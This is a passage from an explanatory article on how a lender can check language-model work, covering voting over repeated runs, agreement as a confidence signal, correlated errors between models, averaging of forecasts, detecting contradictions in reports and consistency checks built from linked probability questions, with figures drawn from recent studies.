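In practice, a model is good at some questions and bad at others. Suppose that it is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the lender's yes-or-no questions and 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, perhaps because they involve an accounting rule that it learned incorrectly. A single run is right 76% of the time overall, and a vote of 11 runs is right about 80% of the time. More runs would hardly help, because the vote already gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, with unlimited voters, the error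 rate equals the share of cases in which a shared cause makes each voter less than 50% likely to be right. In the lender's case, the wrong verdicts would typically win by about nine votes to two, which looks like a comfortable majority.

### How much voting helps newer models

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced majority voting to improve language models' reasoning in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They prompted the model to write out its reasoning, sampled several different chains of reasoning for the same question, and kept the most common final answer. The method needed no extra training and no answer key. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 samples, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

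Newer models leave less room for such gains on easy tests. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, combined 15 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro to each question in a set of competition maths problems. This raised accuracy from 98% to 99.6%, removing four fifths of the remaining errors, at about 15 times the cost. Loo presents this as a poor return, and for most purposes it is. The study is small, and it does not test a plain vote because a second model combined the answers.

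Measuring the share of errors removed also leads to a different conclusion about reasoning models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with and without a written chain of reasoning before the answer, keeping everything else about each model fixed. The chance that two wrong answers matched ($C$ in the formula above) was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on the maths problems, it rose from 38% to 51%. A reasoning model's answers may therefore agree more even when they are wrong.

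That should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half the runs were right, from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Across all eight models Althoubi tested, going from one run to eight removed about a quarter of the errors on the maths problems, for reasoning and non-reasoning models alike. On four other benchmarks, the extra runs removed 16% of errors with reasoning and 9% without. Giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident did not reliably beat a plain majority in any of the 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model.

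Voting does worst on questions that are hard for the model. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Their average scores did not necessarily fall. If voting takes the chance of a right answer from 10% to 0% on one question and from 60% to 100% on another, the average rises by 15 points even though one of the two got worse.

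Agents may gain less from voting because they act as they go. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) cites a study by Mehta in which voting added only zero to two percentage points in multi-step agents. Mehta attributes this to agents committing to early errors, which later votes can't undo.

### Agreement as a measure of confidence

A lender might use repeated runs to decide how far to trust an answer rather than to choose one, for example by accepting any verdict that at least 80% of runs support and sending the rest to a colleague. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this idea with 265,000 answers to GPQA questions and competition maths problems. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course collected the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, each running every question 50 times. Higher agreement was associated with higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons, but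 the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match.

Ding later tested Claude models on 48 of the GPQA questions, running each question ten times. For each model, the table compares how often the most common answer was wrong across all questions with how often it was wrong on questions with high agreement between runs.

| Model on GPQA | Wrong on all questions | Wrong when at least 80% of runs agreed |
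|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step | 42% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |

High agreement between runs was a useful sign that Sonnet's answer was correct, but it was of almost no use for GPT-4.1, which reached 80% agreement on 77% of its questions. A lender can't tell from agreement alone which kind of model it has, so it would need to test the 80% rule on past loans whose outcomes it knows.

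Some of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer stayed the same in only 35% of cases, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 29% (with wide margins of error, since there were 48 questions). If the lender uses a fixed list of verdicts, it should change the order of the list between runs.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that agreement tracked correctness across 36 combinations of models and datasets. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each question ten times and found that small models typically answered 50 to 85% of questions consistently. At low temperatures, models that were more accurate overall were also more accurate on the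 questions they answered consistently, so consistent answers from a less accurate model deserve less trust.

Stopping as soon as the answers converge can also reduce the number of runs needed. In Ding's data, this would have used 60% fewer runs with the same error rate.

Agreement between runs can identify doubtful answers without correcting them. Sethi had a small model answer reworded versions of each request and replaced its first answer when too few of the others matched it. In one test, the agreement score was higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure 99% of the time. But the method changed no task's result, and it used more than four times as many calls as a single run. The lender may get more from sending doubtful cases to a person than from running them again.

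### A study of ChatGPT's accuracy and consistency

Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a study whose figures for accuracy and consistency are easy to confuse. For each of 719 hypotheses from business journals, Mesut Cicek and colleagues asked the free version of ChatGPT ten times whether research had supported it. ChatGPT-3.5 was 76.5% accurate in 2024, and ChatGPT-5 mini was 80% accurate in 2025. Both models are now old, and neither was the strongest available when it was tested.

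The consistency figure of 73% is the share of hypotheses that ChatGPT judged correctly across the ten repeats, so it excludes any hypothesis that ChatGPT misjudged all ten times. On several hypotheses, the answers split five to five.

ChatGPT recognised only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses. If that figure is for the 2025 version, which was wrong 20% of the time overall, at most 24% of the hypotheses were unsupported (20 / 83.6). A program that always answered "true" would then have been perfectly consistent and at least 76% accurate. Ten matching answers of "true" are therefore weak evidence from a model that leans so heavily towards "true", though ten answers of "false" might be stronger evidence.

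### What a second provider's model adds

Different models often make the same mistakes, so running a model from another company does not ensure independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

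After allowing for accuracy and other characteristics, models from the same company shared errors only slightly more often, by 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, two of the best current models may provide less independent evidence than two mediocre ones.

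Some of these shared errors may come from faults in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of these, they all chose the same option. Ding suspects that a minority of the GPQA questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. But bad answer keys are unlikely to explain most of the overlap.

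Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much evidence a panel of different models provides. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. Kohli counted the people's most common label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The formula for effective observations given earlier, with models in place of runs, makes the panel worth

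$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

independent votes. By the same formula, two models are worth 1.44 votes, so the second adds a little under half a vote. Even an unlimited number of such models would never be worth more than about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same label on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. That is much better than the panel's overall accuracy of 72.0%, so agreement was evidence that a label was right. But if the models' errors had been independent, unanimous labels would have been right 99.99% of the time.

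A vote also doesn't always beat one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% while the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But someone without an answer key may not know which model is best. In Kohli's main test, the panel barely beat its best member (71.8%) but did better than the members' average of about 67.5%, so a panel can protect the lender against picking a poor model.

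The benefit of a larger panel is hard to predict. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculated the error rate for unlimited voters that are each right 80% of the time, using error correlations measured between open models from different families. Depending on the correlation, the error rate would fall from 20% to between about 4% and 18%, leaving 21 to 90% of a single model's error.

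Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which may overstate how well panels would do on a report. When there are only a few options, at least one model will usually pick the right one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that all of them got wrong. When the GPQA questions were asked without options, the models sometimes all failed on the same question, and voting can't select the right answer if no model gave it.

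### Why averaging suits a forecast

Averaging repeated runs has a better record in forecasting, where each run estimates the probability of an event. Schoenegger and colleagues found in 2024 that 12 models together were about as accurate as a crowd of 925 people, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

The usual measure of a forecast's error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that two runs put the chance of a default at 60% and 90%. If the borrower defaults, their scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while the score of the averaged forecast, 75%, is 0.0625. If the borrower repays, the scores are 0.36 and 0.81, which average 0.585, against 0.5625 for the averaged forecast. Averaging improves the score by 0.0225 either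 way, because

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y)^2 = (\bar{p} - y)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast from run $i$, $\bar{p}$ is their average and $y$ is the outcome. The last term is the variance of the forecasts, which can't be negative. An averaged forecast therefore never scores worse than its members do on average. A majority vote has no such guarantee, as the 11 runs with a 40% chance of being right showed.

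The same equation shows that averaging gains little when the forecasts are similar. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and averaging them improved on the typical model's score by only 0.0047, or less than 1%. More varied forecasts don't always help, because a wild guess adds variance but also worsens the members' average score. According to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a crowd needs members whose errors are only weakly correlated, which is different from widely spread estimates. If every run overstates the risk of default by 20 points, the average will too.

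Averaging runs of the same system brings modest but useful gains. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging ten runs of its forecasting agent improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140. On another set of questions, most of the gain came from the first five runs. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that averaging ten forecasts from a system built on GPT-5.1 reduced the Brier score by 6.6%. A model they trained to compare the reasoning behind forecasts on related questions reduced it by 9.3%.

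Arguments can't be averaged the way forecasts can. The midpoint between 60% and 90% is a reasonable forecast, but there is no midpoint between a memo that recommends approval because sales are growing and one that recommends refusal because the biggest customer is leaving. A model could merge the two memos, but the result might contain inconsistent claims. Averaging doesn't always work for numbers either. The trends in trading volume described earlier, +6.1% a year in dollars and −4.6% in shares, average +0.75%, which describes neither trend.

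The lender can get some of the benefit by asking each run for a probability of default as well as a memo. It can average the probabilities and use the memos to find out why the probabilities differ. *AIA Forecaster* did something similar with an agent that identified disagreements among ten forecasts and searched for evidence to settle them. This method scored 0.1125, the best of those the paper compared. A model that had to pick the best of the ten forecasts scored 0.1191, barely better than the 0.1199 scored without combining forecasts.

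### A rule for reading the results

If two runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong or the question is underspecified. The lender can rely on this without knowing anything about the model.

Agreement between runs is evidence of truth only to the extent that their errors are independent. The 26% limit calculated earlier for ten matching runs applies to how often the model would give a different answer, not how often it is wrong. The lender can judge what the agreement is worth by considering what the runs had in common. Changing the wording, the order of the options or the provider removes some of this overlap, as does keeping agents from copying each other.

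All of these runs would still use the same accounts from the borrower. If the accounts leave out a debt, every model from every provider may calculate the same ratio. The lender will find the missing debt only by checking the accounts against another source, such as a credit register or the borrower's bank statements.

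## Finding contradictions inside one report

A report contains an internal contradiction when two or more of its claims cannot all be true. A lender can find one in a loan memo without a second run, an answer key or an outside source, but finding it doesn't show which claim is false.

In *TVIR*, Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for contradictions in reports from nine deep research systems. Statements counted as contradictory only if they could not all be true at face value and the report gave no explanation, condition or update that resolved the conflict. For example, a memo that lists 200 staff on one page and 180 on another contradicts itself unless it includes an explanation, such as 20 people having left.

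### Kinds of contradiction

| Kind | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | "Sales rose 20%, from $50 million to $58 million." (The rise is 16%.) |
| Text against table | The text gives year-end cash as $4.3 million, and the table gives $3.4 million. |
| Shifting definition | Debt is 3.1 times earnings on page 2, which counts leases, and 2.4 times on page 6, which leaves them out without mentioning it. |
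| "All" against a listed exception | "All customers pay within 60 days", but an appendix lists one that took 90. |
| Cause asserted after being disclaimed | "The accounts can't show why margins rose" on page 4, and "The new warehouse raised margins" on page 7. |
| Conclusion stronger than the findings | The analysis puts the chance of default at 10%, and the conclusion calls repayment certain. |

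Contradictions in arithmetic and tables are the easiest to settle, because a reader can check them with a calculator or a second look. Rounding explains some mismatches, but not the 20% in the table. Even if the memo rounds both sales figures to the nearest million, the true rise would be between 13.9% and 18.2%.

The other kinds take more judgement. A change of definition is harmless if each page states which definition it uses. Ma and colleagues ignored inconsistent terms unless the inconsistency led to a direct conflict about the same thing. A conclusion can also go beyond the findings without contradicting them. "Sales grew for two years" and "This is a safe borrower" can both be true, but the first is not enough evidence for the second.

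Lists like this depend on the kind of document they cover. For legal texts, *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) uses six types: conflicting dates, numbers, procedures and issuing authorities; reversals of a policy; and differences in scope, such as a rule that applies globally in one passage and only to the Asia-Pacific region in another.

### When every pair is compatible

Three claims can conflict even though any two of them could be true together. Suppose that a memo contains these:

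- Debt was $12 million at the end of March.
- Debt was $9 million at the end of December.
- Debt did not change between March and December.

Comparing a report's claims two at a time will miss a contradiction that only appears when three or more are read together. This often happens with totals. For example, if a report gives revenue of $10 million, costs of $7 million and a profit of $2 million, any two of those figures could be correct, but not all three.

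In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) use the term "conditional contradiction" for a conflict among three statements in which one makes the other two incompatible. In their example, the Smiths always take tropical holidays in winter, they enjoy skiing every winter, and they take only one holiday a year, in winter. All three statements could be true if the Smiths ski near home, so the conflict depends on the unstated assumption that they ski only on holiday. Three-way conflicts often depend on an assumption like this.

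When two annotators looked for these conflicts in 40 generated examples, they found only 17. Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign of how subtle the contradictions are, but some of the examples may not have been contradictions at all. One that they print has identical first and second documents, which can't exclude each other. (That may be a typesetting mistake.)

Checking every set of three claims is impractical, since 120 claims make 280,840 such sets. It is easier to recompute each total from its parts and list the claims about each subject by date, which would expose the contradictions in both the debt and profit examples.

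### Building a claim table

Reading a report from start to finish is an unreliable way to find contradictions. In the evaluation by Mantravadi and colleagues, people who read legal-style documents noticed only 43% of the contradictions planted in them. When annotators judged pairs of statements from the same document, with the surrounding context, they agreed with each other 96% of the time. Annotators can agree and still be wrong, and the tasks differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding the two statements to compare.

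A claim table does this. The lender splits the memo into claims and gives each one a row, with its location, subject, quantity, period and certainty:

| Location | Subject | Quantity or statement | Period | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Debt | $12 million | End of March | Stated as fact |
| Page 3, table | Debt | $9 million | End of December | Stated as fact |
| Page 6 | Debt | No change | March to December | Stated as fact |
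| Page 4 | Margins | The new warehouse raised them | Whole year | "Possibly" |
| Conclusion | Margins | The new warehouse raised them | Whole year | Stated as fact |

Without the period column, the $12 million and $9 million figures would look like a contradiction. The lender also needs the certainty column to notice that the report first presents the claim about the warehouse as a possibility and later states it as a fact.

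Next, the lender recomputes every number that depends on others: percentages, ratios, differences and totals, including the total of each table's rows. A spreadsheet is better for this than a model because it doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, though someone could still mistype the figures.

The lender then groups the claims by subject and compares them within each group. A claim about the warehouse loan belongs under both debt and property. If the same two figures conflict in four places, the lender treats this as one contradiction to resolve.

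Before calling anything a contradiction, the lender should reread the full passage around each claim, including footnotes and column headings. One figure may be before tax and the other after. The memo may also quote the borrower's forecast in order to reject it, in which case the forecast isn't the memo's claim. A model can draft the table, but it may omit the qualification that would have resolved the conflict, so the lender should reread the memo itself and not the model's summary. The same table can also hold the model's answers to follow-up questions, which the next section covers.

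### The cost of comparing everything

A memo with $n$ claims has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to compare, so 120 claims make 7,140 pairs. A person who spent half a minute on each pair would need nearly 60 hours. If the claims fall into 12 groups of ten and the person compares only claims in the same group, there are 45 pairs per group, or 540 in total, which would take four and a half hours.

Software can compare all 7,140 pairs, but the lender still has to read whatever it flags, and almost every pair is harmless. Suppose that the memo contains three true conflicts, and that the software detects 80% of true conflicts (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pairs. The share of its flags that are real, known as precision, is

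$$\frac{rT}{rT + f(P-T)}$$

where $r$ is the recall, $T$ the number of true conflicts, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $P$ the number of pairs.

| | All pairs | Pairs within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 7,140 | 540 |
| True conflicts flagged, on average | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| False alarms, on average | 71.4 | 5.4 |
| Share of flags that are real | 3% | 31% |

A lender who has to read 74 flags to find two or three real ones may well give up, while eight flags are manageable. Without grouping, half the flags would be real only if the software wrongly flagged no more than about one in 3,000 harmless pairs.

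These figures assume that both halves of every conflict are in the same group. Suppose the memo states under "ownership" that the company has no dealings with its directors' families, and under "property" that it rents its warehouse from a director's brother. Grouping by subject would separate the two claims. If one of the three conflicts is split like this, the software finds only 1.6 of the three on average (53%), and 23% of its flags are real.

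Putting claims in more than one group reduces this risk. The lender can also compare each claim the recommendation depends on with every other claim in the memo. Ten such claims add at most 1,100 pairs and, at the assumed rate, about 11 false alarms. Claims that use words such as "all", "none", "never" and "only" are also worth checking against the whole memo, since a single exception would contradict them.

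### How well software judges pairs

The traditional tool for comparing pairs of sentences is an entailment model, which classifies whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. It is fast, but it compares just two texts at a time, so it can't find a contradiction that appears only when three statements are combined.

Mantravadi and colleagues combined one with GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o judge only a selection of pairs, to avoid the cost of comparing everything. For each sentence, the software first picked up to five others with high cosine similarity. As described earlier, that score often fails to distinguish a statement from its negation, but this hardly matters when the aim is only to find sentences on the same topic. The entailment model then labelled the pairs, and GPT-4o judged those that it had labelled contradictory or was unsure about. The final score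 was

$$s = \frac{p_E\,\ell_E + p_G\,\ell_G}{p_E + p_G}$$

where $\ell$ is 1 if a model (E for entailment, G for GPT-4o) finds a contradiction and 0 if it doesn't, and $p$ is that model's confidence. The system flagged a pair if $s$ was above 0.5. When the two models disagreed, the more confident one therefore decided the matter.

The test documents were 50 synthetic contracts, policies and similar texts for a fictional aerospace company.

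| Detector | Recall, same document | Precision, same document | Recall, different documents | Precision, different documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model only | 81.6% | 37.3% | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o only | 76.3% | 74.4% | 88.2% | 31.9% |
| Combined | 89.5% | 89.5% | 76.5% | 66.1% |

The combination did much better than either model alone, but a lender shouldn't expect 89.5% precision on a real memo. The test used only planted contradictions and pairs that at least one detector had flagged. The published figures imply that 38 of the 100 pairs from the same document were real contradictions, compared with three in 7,140 in the example above. The reported recall may also be too high, because the test left out any accidental contradiction that every detector missed.

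The first filter also discarded bullet points, numbers and sentences of fewer than ten words. This may do little harm in a contract, but in a loan memo it would remove "Debt was $9 million at the end of December" and many of the other claims most worth checking.

### How well models check whole documents

Most people would paste in a report and ask whether it contradicts itself. Research on this is fairly recent, and earlier work mostly compared isolated sentences. In 2023, Mündler and colleagues had a model write a second sentence for the same place in a text and checked whether it contradicted the first. This exposes a model's inconsistency but does not search a finished report for contradictions. ContraDoc, a dataset that Li, Raheja and Kumar introduced the same year, tests that kind of search. According to Gokul and colleagues, GPT-4 did only slightly better on it than random guessing.

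Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. ContraDoc contains 449 documents with one contradictory sentence each and 442 with none. The documents average about 38 sentences. Some of the contradictions are unlikely to appear in a loan memo. For example, a rescue team searches for a boy "worriedly" in one sentence and "happily" in another.

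| Method | Recall | Precision | Consistent documents wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 76.3% | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Majority vote over several runs | 78.7% | 71.8% | 29.7% |
| Asking the model to review its answer | 67.0% | 81.5% | 14.4% |

When 40% of sound documents trigger a false alarm, a single "yes" is weak evidence of a contradiction. Asking GPT-4o to review its answer removed most of the false alarms but lowered recall somewhat. The same step was not worthwhile with the weaker Llama 3.2-90B, whose recall fell from 61.6% to 26.7%.

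A model can also correctly say that a document contradicts itself without identifying the contradiction. When GPT-4o correctly answered "yes" to a direct question about whether a document contradicted itself, its quoted evidence included the planted sentence only 70% of the time. It both flagged the document and quoted the planted sentence in 54% of the contradictory documents. A lender should therefore ask for the conflicting sentences and ignore any verdict that comes without them.

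Models also tend to stop too early. Tan and colleagues joined pairs of self-contradictory documents to make 224 longer ones with two planted faults each. Asked once, GPT-4o never quoted both faults. The researchers then deleted the sentences it had quoted and asked again, repeating this until it found nothing more. The combined lists averaged about eight sentences and included both faults in 35% of the documents. When GPT-4o had to cut each list down to the truly inconsistent sentences, that share fell to 5%. A lender who wants to find every contradiction is better off keeping the full list and checking it by hand.

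Gokul and colleagues tested a harder version, in which the contradiction could be anywhere in a set of documents. They took texts from a question-answering dataset and had Claude 3 Sonnet add conflicts to about 62% of 1,867 sets. The best set-up, Claude 3 Sonnet with an instruction to think step by step, was right 95.1% of the time when it reported a conflict, but it detected only 56.6% of the conflicts. Its accuracy was 71%, compared with about 62% for a program that always reported a conflict.

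The 95.1% would be lower in a collection where conflicts were rare. By these figures, the model wrongly flagged about 5% of the sets without a conflict. If only one set in ten had contained a conflict, about 56% of the model's flags would have been right.

Results depended heavily on the wording of the request. Telling models to think step by step raised Sonnet's recall from 29.6% to 56.6% but lowered Llama 3.3-70B's from 53.5% to 19.8%. Most models also did better at detecting contradictions of a document's most important statement than of its least important one, so finding no contradictions may be weak evidence that the details are consistent.

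The two studies that compared documents had opposite results on whether contradictions are harder to find within one document or between two. In the legal texts, contradictions within one document were easier to detect. In the tests by Gokul and colleagues, the best set-up detected 89% of the contradictions between two documents, but none detected more than 46% of those within one. This may be because the legal detectors judged sentences that software had already paired, while the models in the other study had to find the sentences themselves. If so, giving a model the grouped claims from a claim table should work better than giving it the whole memo, although neither study tested this.

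Current models may well find contradictions better than GPT-4o and the Claude 3 models, which are old, but evidence for this is limited. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) benchmarks smaller open-weight models and leaves to future work whether larger frontier models are better at detecting contradictions. It also raises the possibility that models notice a contradiction while reasoning but fail to mention it in the answer.

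### Contradictions that nobody planted

The tests behind all the recall and precision figures above use planted contradictions, as do the tests of whole-paper review in a later section. Researchers can score these tests because they know which contradictions were planted, but planting also determines what the contradictions look like. Mantravadi and colleagues told their model to directly contradict a specific, important sentence and banned words such as "however" and "may". In one example from Gokul and colleagues, a sentence saying that a basketball player reached an all-time top five comes immediately before one saying that he did not.

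Contradictions in a real loan memo are more likely to come from combining two sources, two dates or two definitions. Only five of the 48 contradictions within single legal documents were numerical, and only one of the 56 between documents was. These tests therefore provide little evidence about the contradictions that matter most in a financial report.

Ma and colleagues looked for contradictions that AI systems had produced by themselves. They gave 100 research tasks in English and Chinese to nine deep research systems, mostly built on models from late 2025. GPT-5.2 counted the distinct contradictions in each report. A report with none scored 100, one or two contradictions gave 90, three or four gave 80, and so on. The published averages don't include the counts, but they imply a rough range, assuming that hardly any report had more than 16 contradictions.

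| System | Average consistency score | Implied contradictions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Manus-1.6 | 92.4 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Gemini-3-Pro Deep Research | 88.5 | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet with search | 84.0 | 2.2 to 3.2 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 80.9 | 2.8 to 3.8 |
| TVIR-Agent with Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 76.2 | 3.8 to 4.8 |

GPT-5.2 reported these contradictions, and people did not confirm them. Its instructions were to be as strict as possible, which probably produced some false alarms, and it must also have missed some real conflicts. The scores hardly changed when it judged the reports three times, but it could have repeated the same mistakes. The researchers compared the automated scores with human ratings for overall text quality, but not for the contradiction counts. The table is better evidence that contradictions are common in such reports than of exactly how many there are.

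The lowest-scoring system was TVIR-Agent, the researchers' own, running on Claude-4.5-Sonnet. The same model scored 84.0 in Anthropic's product. Ma and colleagues suggest that longer, more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent. This makes sense, because doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could conflict.

TVIR-Agent's writing process may also contribute. It writes one section at a time, and for each new section it receives the titles, summaries and subheadings of the earlier ones, but not their full text. If section 2 gives a market's size as $40 billion and the summary omits the figure, the agent could give $46 billion in section 5 because it can't see the earlier number. The study did not test this explanation separately from length. Still, if a lender knows that a system writes this way, the best place to start checking is claims about the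 same subject in different sections.

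## Testing a model's answers with linked questions

A loan memo may give the borrower's chance of default only once, leaving no other claim in the memo to check it against. The lender can test the figure by asking the model further questions whose answers must be consistent with it. This is most useful when nobody knows the right answer yet. If the model puts the chance of a default next year at 10% and the chance of no default at 75%, at least one figure is wrong, whether or not the borrower defaults.

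Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) explain how linked questions can expose a model's mistakes in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The true answers to logically related questions must be consistent with each other, so a model that gives inconsistent answers has made at least one mistake. In one of their examples, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win without doing so.

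### Relations that answers must satisfy

Here $P(A)$ is the probability that $A$ happens, and $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ given that $A$ happens.

| Relation | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$ | The chances of default and of no default add up to 100%. |
| Paraphrase | $P(A) = P(A')$ if $A'$ means the same as $A$ | "Will it default by June?" and "Will a default occur before July?" get the same answer. |
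| Ordering | $P(A) \le P(B)$ if $A$ implies $B$ | A default within one year is no more likely than a default within two. |
| Change over time | $x_t \le x_{t+1}$ for a running total | The number of people who have climbed Everest can't fall between 2032 and 2036. |
| Conditional | $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$ | See the second case below. |
| Total probability | $P(B) = P(A)P(B \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)P(B \mid \text{not } A)$ | The overall risk of default is a weighted average of the risks with and without the biggest customer. |

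### What an inconsistency is worth to a bettor

Treating probabilities as prices gives a measure of how much they conflict. Suppose a bet on $A$ pays $1 if $A$ happens, and anyone can buy or sell it at the model's probability. If $P(A) = 0.6$ and $P(\text{not } A) = 0.5$, a bettor can sell one bet on each and collect $1.10. Exactly one bet pays out, so the bettor owes $1 and keeps $0.10 whatever happens.

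For the second case, let $A$ be the loss of the borrower's biggest customer and $B$ be a default by the borrower. The model answers $P(A) = 0.5$, $P(B \mid A) = 0.4$ and $P(A \text{ and } B) = 0.3$. No answer looks odd on its own, but the first two imply that the third should be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

A bettor can profit from this too. The bettor sells the bet on both events for $0.30, buys a bet on $B$ for $0.40 that is refunded if $A$ doesn't happen, and buys four tenths of a bet on $A$ for $0.20. The net cost is $0.30. If both events happen, the bettor receives $1.40 and pays out $1. If only $A$ happens, the bet on $A$ pays $0.40, and if $A$ doesn't happen, the refund is $0.40. The bettor makes $0.10 in every case.

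Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a score that works for every kind of check. Their bettor trades with an automated market maker, which changes the price as the bettor trades. Moving the price of a bet from $p_0$ to $p'$ earns $\ln p' - \ln p_0$ if the event happens, and $\ln(1-p') - \ln(1-p_0)$ if it doesn't. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee. For negation it is

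$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{P(A)\,(1-P(\text{not } A))} + \sqrt{(1-P(A))\,P(\text{not } A)}\right)$$

With prices of 0.6 and 0.5, the square roots are 0.548 and 0.447, and $V$ is about 0.01. That is a tenth of the profit at fixed prices, because the bettor's own trades push the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45, where they add up to 1 and no profit is left.

The logarithms give more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is 0.10 away from 1, but they score about 0.057. That seems right for a lender, since the difference between a 1% and an 11% risk of default matters more than one between 50% and 60%.

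### How often models fail

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasting questions. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 20 percentage points above or below 100% in 10.9% of pairs, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Rewording a question changed GPT-4's forecast by more than 20 percentage points in 12.5% of cases. Fluri and colleagues also asked the identical question four times to measure random variation, which explained less than a fifth of the large discrepancies.

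GPT-4's failure rate was much higher on a check of conditional probabilities, at 58.8%, but this figure isn't comparable with the others. The score was the square root of the gap between two products, so a gap of just 0.04 was enough to count as a failure.

More capable systems also fail some checks. Leela Chess Zero plays chess better than any human, but rotating or mirroring a position, which made no difference to the game, changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%, though errors that large were very rare. For 78 of the 1,560 suspects in a test of bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

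These language models are old. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent ones on the total probability rule, with fictional evidence so that they couldn't answer from memory. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often some of them were right in the past. One question asks for the probability of closure. Others, each in a separate conversation, ask how likely it is that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful, and how likely closure is if the newspaper is careful or careless. The correct answers fit together:

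$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Potash measured the gap between a model's direct answer and the figure implied by its other answers in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. To separate contradictions from noise, some questions appeared in three wordings. If $\bar r_i$ is the average gap for item $i$ across the wordings, $\hat\sigma^2$ the variance between wordings and $n$ the number of items, the size of the persistent gap is

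$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{3}}$$

The subtraction removes the noise that remains after averaging three wordings. (If the result is negative, the gap counts as zero.)

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Average error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.38 |
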